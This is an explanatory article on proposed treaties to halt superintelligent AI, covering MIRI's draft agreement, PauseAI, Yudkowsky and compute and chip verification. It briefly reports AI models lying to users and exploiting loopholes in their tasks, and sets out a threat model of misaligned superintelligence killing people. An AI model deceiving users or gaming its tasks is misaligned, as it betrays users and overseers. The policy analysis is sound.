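# Proposals for an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI

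## The argument for a worldwide halt and the proposals of 2023

A treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI would oblige governments to stop work that could lead to AI far more capable than people. Several groups have proposed such a treaty since 2023 because they fear that this AI could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called for one in TIME in March 2023. An open letter on aitreaty.org followed in October. PauseAI, a campaign group that started the same year, keeps a treaty outline on its website and revises it occasionally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which came from MIRI in November 2025, is the most detailed text. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full agreement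 but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The MIRI draft also defines it, for legal purposes, as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train a modern AI model with an automated process that adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) to improve its outputs. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that the chips perform. Running the finished model is called inference.

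A halt, in MIRI's sense, is an open-ended worldwide stop to work that makes general AI more capable. A pause has a fixed length, and a slowdown lets the work continue, but later or under conditions. Campaigners use these words loosely. PauseAI, despite its name, wants a halt. According to its *Theory of Change*, it aims to stop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) everywhere until people can build it safely and under democratic control. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats a conditional slowdown among the few leading developers as the version worth debating, and calls the global off switch a "cartoon". Yudkowsky and MIRI want more or less that kind of off switch for the largest training runs.

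### Why the stop would have to be global

The case for a halt is a chain of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to align ASI.
2. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce it.
3. One failure, anywhere, could kill everyone.
4. If some developers stop and others carry on, the others overtake them.
5. So the stop must cover every country, and somebody must enforce it.

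Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they offer intuitions about alignment rather than a proof. A model's behaviour comes from hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights set by training, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read these weights to learn why the model made a choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, or edit them by hand to give the model a particular goal. The rest of the case comes from failures at easier problems. Developers cannot reliably prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs that draw out outputs a developer tries to block. They also cannot stop models from exploiting loopholes in their tasks or lying to users. Given these failures, Scher and colleagues see little reason to expect developers to succeed with a system cleverer than they are.

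These failures are good evidence that present methods do not give reliable control, but weaker evidence about what better methods could do. Most of the dispute is about how to get those better methods. One school wants to keep building up to the strongest AI that people can still confidently control, and then have that AI do much of the safety research. Yudkowsky had already mocked a version of this plan in TIME, writing that OpenAI intended to make a future AI "do our AI alignment homework" and that merely hearing the plan should make a sensible person panic. The main disagreement is over whether an AI can be clever enough to solve the hard parts of alignment while still being too weak to be dangerous. MIRI's side thinks it can't, but nobody has shown this either way.

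The claim that nobody will see ASI coming affects how early a treaty must restrict AI development. Yudkowsky thought a laboratory could conceivably cross a critical line without noticing. Scher and colleagues argue that once AI can automate AI research, each generation of systems could help build the next, and substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. They cite forecasters whose median dates for that automation fall between 2028 and 2033. A rule that forbade only ASI itself would therefore apply too late. An earlier treaty sketch on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had already concluded that, because of the uncertainty, states would have to give up any activity that materially advances toward ASI.

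The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, disagrees about whether there will be a warning in time. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, its 2024 piece for TIME, proposed that development pause only when the public AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries judge that AI is too close to a loss of control. This would spare a great deal of useful AI and leave the decision to people who test models professionally. But it relies on a test that detects the danger in time, and the MIRI side says nobody has one. The Observatory grants that deciding how close is too close will remain difficult. If the step from automated research to ASI takes several years, regular testing might well catch it. If it takes a few months, the institutes would have to recognise the danger, persuade their governments and stop the work before the next round of training.

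Scher and colleagues separate misaligned ASI from other dangers of AI, such as economic upheaval, new biological weapons and police states with perfect surveillance. They think humanity can probably survive those other dangers. A misaligned ASI might kill people on purpose, to keep them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals in which human survival plays no part. Yudkowsky adds that there would be no second attempt, because engineers usually learn from failures and this one would kill them.

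There are two replies to this argument. The first is that an ASI that cared about people even slightly might leave them the Earth, since the planet is a tiny share of the resources within its reach. Giving an ASI even that much concern for people would take some success at alignment. The Existential Risk Observatory raises the second reply in *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), which is that aligned AI could protect people against an unaligned ASI if the balance between attack and defence allows it. A strong aligned defender would change the argument, but somebody would have to solve alignment before anyone built an unaligned ASI.

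The premise about being overtaken is the least controversial of the four. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* describes a tragedy of the commons in which the country that builds advanced AI keeps much of the benefit while the whole world carries the risk, so no country has much reason to stop by itself. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up within a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the current frontier, and MIRI does not claim to know how far that frontier is from ASI, but a short lead still cannot hold off the rest of the world for decades.

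Advocates of a halt therefore demand enforcement as well as signatures. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI said he would want to make sure that other parties were not developing ASI, and would not "just want to take them at their word".

### Why MIRI thinks a 10% risk is enough

Yudkowsky regards extinction as the obvious result of building ASI under present conditions. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They compare this with the nuclear industry and other fields, where societies take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Those ratios imply roughly a one-in-a-few-thousand chance of losing a few thousand lives, whereas a 10% chance of extinction amounts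 to about 800 million expected deaths.

One source for the 10% figure is a 2023 survey cited in the draft, in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. In the same year, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. Neither man's wording means quite the same as extinction. All of these estimates are personal judgements about a machine that does not exist, whereas a nuclear regulator can study the reactor.

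Even if the 10% estimate were a hundred times too high, the remaining chance would be one in a thousand, or about eight million expected deaths, and regulators take risks of that size seriously. The argument is weaker on the drawbacks of a halt. Precautions at a nuclear plant mostly cost money, but Scher and colleagues list more serious harms from their own agreement: lost benefits from better AI, some new openings for authoritarian rule, the end of America's technological lead, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. Using force against countries that break the rules could add the risk of war. If extinction were nearly certain, almost any of these harms would be worth accepting, but at 10% one has to ask how much harm the halt would do and how much of the danger it would remove.

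MIRI researchers name four other plans for reducing the danger: strict government licensing of AI, early help for people building defences, a single joint global project in place of a race, and a sprint by one side while it slows its opponents. They reject all four as answers to misalignment because none of the people who would be in charge, including regulators, knows how to align the resulting system. They concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technology, but treat ASI as an exception. Someone who doubts the argument about misalignment may still have reasons to want a halt, since it would also hold back mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states.

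### The six-month letter and Yudkowsky's refusal

The TIME article was a reply to a much milder demand. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would oversee.

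In answers published on 31 March, FLI (2023) stressed that the pause would affect only a very small number of developers and would leave existing products and most research alone. It said the amount of computation in a training run could serve as a proxy for a system's power. FLI acknowledged that the regulation it wanted would undoubtedly take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would build political will for it.

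FLI also responded to the worry that other countries would catch up during a pause, saying that six months was too short for that. This is consistent with MIRI's later estimate that a Chinese company would draw level about six months into an American pause. It is difficult to see how a pause by one country could be both short enough to be safe for that country and long enough to solve a hard scientific problem.

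Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing and said he respected the people who had signed the letter. He refused to join them because, in his view, it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote in TIME that AI had taken more than 60 years of research to reach its present abilities. Making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, or some thirty years, with no room for a fatal mistake. He would have backed a six-month moratorium as part of a plan for survival, but he knew of no such plan.

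He asked for this instead:

- The moratorium on new large training runs would be indefinite and worldwide.
- Governments and militaries would get no exception. Yudkowsky could imagine one for AI trained solely on problems in biology, without text from the internet and without the ability to talk or plan, but he would drop even that if it complicated matters.
- States would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which developers train their models.
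- They would set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the years as better algorithms got more out of each operation.
- They would track every GPU sold, and make agreements at once to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad.

He also wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This demand drew most of the attention, and he had to clarify it within two days.

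The thirty-year figure is a guess by analogy. The time it took to make AI capable is weak evidence of how long it will take to make it safe, and Yudkowsky claimed only that such a span would be reasonable. But his objection to the letter does not depend on the exact figure. Even if alignment takes only five years, a six-month stop would leave developers almost where they started. The falling ceiling on computation is the more original part of the list. A fixed limit would become less effective over time, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

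### The aitreaty.org letter

The open letter at aitreaty.org took up the falling ceiling seven months later and left out most of the rest. Its organisers, led by the British forecaster Tolga Bilge, released it on 30 October 2023, two days before governments met at the UK AI Safety Summit, the first global summit on the subject. They wanted the summit to set up a working group that would write a blueprint for a treaty. The letter had four components:

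- Countries would agree on thresholds for the computation that may go into training any one model, with a procedure to lower them as algorithms improve.
- A joint laboratory would pool money and expertise for AI safety. The model was CERN, the European centre for particle physics.
- People everywhere would get access to safe AI models through their APIs, the interfaces by which outside software sends requests to a model. Countries that can use good AI have less reason to race for their own.
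- An international commission would monitor compliance.

According to PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, the Chinese AI governance expert Yi Zeng, the physicist and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Luke Muehlhauser, then on the board of Anthropic, also signed. A board member of a leading AI company would probably not have endorsed the demands in TIME.

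Such a mixed group could agree largely because the text named no figure for the thresholds. Depending on the figure, a falling threshold could stop nearly all progress from larger training runs or stop nobody for years. The signatories' comments suggest that some had the weaker reading in mind. Bengio wrote that companies whose systems exceed some level of computation should have to be "demonstrably safe", which is a condition for continuing. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear nonproliferation, called an AI treaty feasible and pointed to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, though none of those stopped a technology in which private companies had invested so heavily.

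A separate draft from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, was firmer on the central point, with a main clause that banned the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. It also provided for emergency response plans, whistleblower protection and a promise to avoid an arms race. It left the creation of an agency to enforce the cap to later negotiations.

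### PauseAI's treaty text

PauseAI's outline gives more detail on how a treaty would work. Its main proposal is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In the February 2025 version (PauseAI, 2025), the agency would approve new training runs above a certain size (PauseAI's example is one billion parameters), approve deployments after testers had examined the model for dangerous capabilities, and hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

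A stricter rule covers the most powerful general systems. States would allow their training only if someone could guarantee their safety, and would require oversight during the training. If alignment proved unsolvable, states would never allow it. The rule applies to a system if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is expected by its makers to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt.

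No developer can guarantee the safety of a general model today, so the rule requiring a guarantee works as a ban for as long as that remains true. The example threshold for approval, one billion parameters, is low by current standards, and an agency that took it literally would have to process applications from universities and hobbyists. Such a low threshold is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's assurance in *Mitigating pause failures* that it would ban only the largest general models, although requiring approval is less restrictive than a ban.

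In October 2024, PauseAI's proposal still set the limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and called for every member state of the United Nations to sign (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later, the rule no longer named GPT-4, but the limits on parameters and FLOP were unchanged, and the examination score of 86% was about what GPT-4 had achieved. Instead of requiring every member state to sign, the proposal now called for a process that no single country could block.

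By April 2026 the outline had named the agency the AI Safety Agency and added a veto. PauseAI (2026) would let a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" block the deployment of any superhuman AI system, even a safe one. The coalition could also object to details, such as the system's instructions or the values its makers instil in it. The veto rests on an argument already in the older versions, that a superintelligence is too powerful for a single company or country to control. Even perfect alignment would not settle whose goals the system should serve, and the veto gives countries without AI companies a say in that.

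It also makes the halt easier to enter than to leave. No single government could block the treaty, but a group of governments could keep a safe system switched off because they disliked its values. The required size of that group is therefore one of the most important numbers in the scheme, but the phrase "sufficiently large" leaves it unspecified.

PauseAI looks further ahead than the others who made proposals in 2023. It expects the cost of training to fall until somebody could build a dangerous system for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home computers. It therefore suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving hardware. In 2025 it compared the limits on publishing to the ban on illegal pornography. The 2026 version of its proposal makes a better comparison, to the control of dangerous research in biosecurity.

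### How the three proposals differ

| | What stops | For how long | Who may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME | Large training runs and large GPU clusters | Indefinitely; perhaps thirty years or more | Only those who train below a falling ceiling; no exception for governments or militaries |
| aitreaty.org letter | Training above an agreed amount of computation, which falls over time | No term given | Developers below the threshold, a joint safety laboratory, and users of safe models |
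| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI, unless somebody can guarantee its safety | Until AI is safe and under democratic control; forever if alignment is unsolvable | Makers of narrow AI, and makers of smaller models with the agency's approval |

Yudkowsky's proposal follows most directly from the argument for a halt and is the hardest on ordinary users, because the clusters he would close run existing models as well as train new ones. The aitreaty.org signatories tried to keep the benefits of AI and spread them. Of the three, only PauseAI sets a numerical threshold for the ban, 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the limit in MIRI's 2025 draft.

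## Limits on training and chips, and how they would be checked

The MIRI draft limits the computation used in a training run and the chips that perform it, both of which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They kept the same thresholds when they republished the main text in the 2026 proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The main change since November 2025 is a limit on the memory of small clusters. MIRI added it in April 2026, after one of its researchers studied how someone could spread a forbidden training run over many small clusters.

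### What developers could still train

The agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, which means further training of a finished model and would include any training of a model older than the agreement. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. States cannot stop people from using those copies, but Scher and colleagues think states can keep people from improving them much.

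Developers need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, but they need it for larger runs that stay under the ban. The government concerned first reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, and provides all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on a list of permitted methods, since a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. During the run, the agency can ask for saved copies of the model and can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

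The agency can exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption. Exempt training runs may exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. These exemptions are much more generous than Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology and allow a good deal of useful AI work to continue, but they require someone to decide when a large medical model has become a general one.

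The ban would prohibit training runs as large as some that developers have already completed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of which was GPT-4. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the low thresholds by citing fundamental uncertainty about how much training makes a model dangerous. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships under it.

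### What sixteen chips can do

The rules on chips start at 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. Anyone may keep that many without telling the authorities, but a larger set is a covered chip cluster and has to go into a monitored facility. The reason for choosing 16 is a matter of arithmetic. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen at full use perform

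16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days. The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, so it takes 731 days, or about two years. These times assume the chips are fully busy, which no real training run achieves. Scher and colleagues reach the same times by assuming 50% use and a less precise number format in which the chips work twice as fast.

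An owner of sixteen unregistered chips could therefore break the 10^22 FLOP rule in just over a week without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far looked harmless. The same owner would have to run the chips nonstop for two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP, and the chips would be out of date by then.

### Finding the chips and keeping count of them

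Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state must find all covered clusters on its territory, move them to declared facilities and send the agency a register. The register lists their location, type, quantity, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the agency has to approve the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Large data centres can stay where they are. Owners of small clusters keep ownership, as all owners do, but may have to send their clusters to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

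The largest sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and heat. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity, in case someone had turned one into a data centre. Smaller clusters leave fewer traces, so the authorities would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers, undercover purchases and payments to owners who come forward.

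Scher and colleagues set out a timetable in an appendix. It roughly follows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the Strict Threshold:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |

This order of work is sensible, but it conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days for every covered cluster. Under MIRI's own timetable, states would still be looking for clusters of 16 to 100 chips long after that deadline.

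New chips are easier to track because few firms can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines this requires. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory AI chips use. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The two governments could also cap annual production so that no state could stockpile chips for a breakout. China's own chip industry complicates this, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, still describes new production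 as much easier to track than chips already sold.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that growth were steady, the chips sold in the latest twelve months would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Some critics conclude from such proportions that searching for old chips is a waste of effort. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips. Ten thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether they are a tenth of the world's stock or a thousandth.

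*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, covers this in much less detail. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced hardware, with no definition of "large", which might be enough if they trust each other.

### Checking what the chips do

Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training, which is called chip-use verification. One approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a large model together must exchange a great deal of data, whereas a few chips can run a finished model by themselves. With limited connections, the owner can still serve customers but will struggle to train a large model.

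The cruder methods already exist. Inspectors can live on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. If these methods do not give enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. That would work today, but it would also shut down the existing AI services that the agreement is supposed to preserve.

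Finer methods would use security features built into the chips, which could report where a chip is and what it is doing, or let the authorities disable it remotely. Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take two to five years to develop, and think engineers could then fit them to existing chips in another year or two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI training, relies more heavily on such technology, including tamper-proof limits on the FLOP that a chip will perform. MIRI's plan can start earlier because it begins with inspectors.

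MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, describes three newer techniques:

- Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on it.
- Naci Cankaya and colleagues proposed a device that keeps a coded record of everything entering or leaving a facility. Auditors can later ask the owner to send the same inputs again and check that the records match.
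- Cankaya also showed that an auditor who knows the details of a facility's setup can repeat its inference exactly, even on different hardware. Auditors used to settle for an approximate match, which left room to hide information in the differences.

Barnett wants these methods to get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments, which is a much harder test than a workshop demonstration. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* names three measures that researchers should prove first: reliable evidence of what a chip's processor and memory are doing, frequent wiping of the memory, and very accurate recomputation of outputs. It predicts that without them, training "would hardly slow at all". Cankaya's result is progress on recomputation. Until the other two measures are ready, the agreement would depend on inspectors, and on shutting off the power when they are unsure.

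### Whether compute measures danger

*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, raises the common objection that FLOP are a poor guide to what a model can do and a worse one to the harm it can cause. Better data can make a small model stronger than a large one, and much of the risk depends on how people use a model. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer, which does not add to the FLOP counted in training.

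Scher and colleagues agree that compute is only a proxy. They use it because inspectors can count it beforehand, and they would have the agency test models from the monitored band and adjust the thresholds based on the results. This seems reasonable for a halt, which can use a rough measure if the limit is low enough, though such a limit would also forbid many harmless models. It would work poorly for ordinary regulation that aims to catch only the dangerous models, because that requires an accurate measure. As for longer reasoning, Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of it may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

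### Training over many small clusters

A more serious difficulty is that someone breaking the treaty could connect many small clusters over the internet. Each cluster would train a copy of the model on its own part of the data, and the clusters would combine their results from time to time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way, and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart expected that a government that wanted to cheat would accept the loss of efficiency. In their example, a government could easily afford to split a run over 20 data centres even if this made it 30% more expensive.

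The MIRI draft has always forbidden splitting a large cluster into small, unregistered nodes, since chips that work together over a network count as one cluster. Such networks are hard to find. An inspector who found one node would see a legal number of chips, and its owner could deny any connection to the rest. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman simulated such networks and concluded that they could produce frontier-level models. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the Strict Threshold, would take less than $4 billion of hardware in nodes too small to require registration.

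MIRI responded by adding a memory limit. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cluster now also has to register if it has more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount on sixteen H100s. Without this limit, a cheater could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed and fit a large model into each node. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many nodes. With tens of thousands of sites and technicians visiting each one, somebody would probably reveal the operation.

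That is convincing for frontier-scale runs, but less so near the Strict Threshold. If sixteen H100s need two years for 10^24 FLOP, ten such sets need about 73 days, ignoring the losses from slow connections between them. They would cost around $5 million at 2025 prices, and a few people could maintain them. The memory limit would not stop them, because each set has exactly the permitted amount. The scheme is therefore much better at preventing a secret run of 10^26 FLOP than one of 10^24. This matters little as long as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is harmless.

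Hidden chips make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In one place, 100,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. A site of that size would be hard to conceal, but intelligence agencies may struggle to find sites of 1,000 chips, and even domestic police would have difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to open military data centres. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which makes it easier for the great powers to sign but also makes those sites better places to hide a project.

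### How fast the thresholds wear out

All these limits weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3). Sixteen H100s could then do in a week what now takes them two years, and the training would be legal without permission unless the agency had lowered the thresholds.

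The rate is uncertain, and most of the other estimates are higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds a factor of about three a year, but for the fall in the price of running models, not in training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a factor of about 60, based on the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. It weights the levels subjectively.

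| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^22 FLOP buys what 10^24 buys today | What 10^24 FLOP buys after one year, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 2 years | 10^25 |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 6 × 10^25 |

Some evidence suggests that progress would be slower under a halt. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that most of the gains in training language models came from a few methods that help large runs far more than small ones. If so, a three-fold gain at the frontier could be much smaller on sixteen chips. A survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest advances also took a lot of compute to develop, so a limit on training would slow the research too. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language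 models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

MIRI's main remedy is a ban on the research that produces these gains. Without one, the agency would have to keep lowering the thresholds and the permitted size of a cluster, until it was inspecting people's home computers. Scher and colleagues do not know whether such inspections are possible and think they would be wrong in any case.

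### Whether the scheme is still sufficient in late 2026

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent ASI if states adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could change this. Even at the slowest rate of progress in the table, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 achieves as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP did a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3's run was that size, so the Strict Threshold now allows models at least close to the best of mid-2025. At the fastest rate, it allows models that are considerably more capable. MIRI set the threshold low to absorb some progress of this kind, and negotiators could lower it further, so the limit on training probably still works.

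The greater doubt is about existing models. MIRI's proposal would let people run them freely, on the assumption that none could do serious harm or greatly speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up research that much. Barnett made the same assumption a year later, while describing companies as racing to automate AI research. He offers no measurements to support the assumption, and he concedes that nobody can reliably translate test results into a level of risk.

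If the assumption is false, the limit of sixteen chips is far too high. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models need about 1,000 GB, which fits into the 1,280 GB of memory that anyone may own without registering it. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because no state could prove to the others that it had kept no copy. Inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, on clusters much smaller than the ones MIRI already expects to have trouble finding.

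## Bans on research, action against violators, and the end of the halt

The MIRI draft also bans some research, because better algorithms would gradually undo the limits on training and chips. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea", but they worry especially about sudden jumps in efficiency, which could come with little warning. The transformer, for example, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Somebody might also find an alternative to deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks, that needs so few chips that counting them would no longer help. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests to Scher and colleagues that much more efficient methods exist.

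### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly raise its abilities or cut the computation it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the FLOP thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would also make a secret data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity

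A division of the Coalition Technical Body, with a representative from each member state, would classify this work as either controlled or banned research. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted. Article VIII does not say how large an improvement has to be before the restrictions apply, so the division would decide most of the hard cases.

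Under Article IX, each government would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier models. However, around 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions know the basics.

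The interviews would therefore cover the people who build frontier models today much better than an outsider with a new idea. Scher and colleagues concede that developing an alternative to deep learning might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Such a group would escape the chip rules and probably the interviews too. The researcher's own government may also supervise the interviews. Supervision is meant to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but it would also discourage honest answers. Anonymous reporting may work better. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and voids any contract that forbids them to speak.

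*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) surveys ways to check compliance with a research ban. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable. The research ban is therefore less developed than the chip rules, even though the chip rules depend on it to stay effective.

### Free inquiry and surveillance

MIRI's main precedent for restricting ideas is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person works it out. Whether this is constitutional is unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous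 experiments with recombinant DNA. Both precedents concern fields that were small at the time, whereas universities all over the world teach machine learning and companies already hold much of the relevant knowledge.

Scher and colleagues hope the ban will do almost no damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. It would restrict alignment research too, since much of that research consists of new ways to train models. Someone with a promising alignment method would need the agency to add it to the list of permitted techniques before trying it on a medium-sized model.

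The political objection is that the treaty would create a system of surveillance. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post about an earlier MIRI paper, calls MIRI's measures an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and warns that they may do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent. It objects to chip tracking, built-in kill switches and centralised data centres because governments could abuse them.

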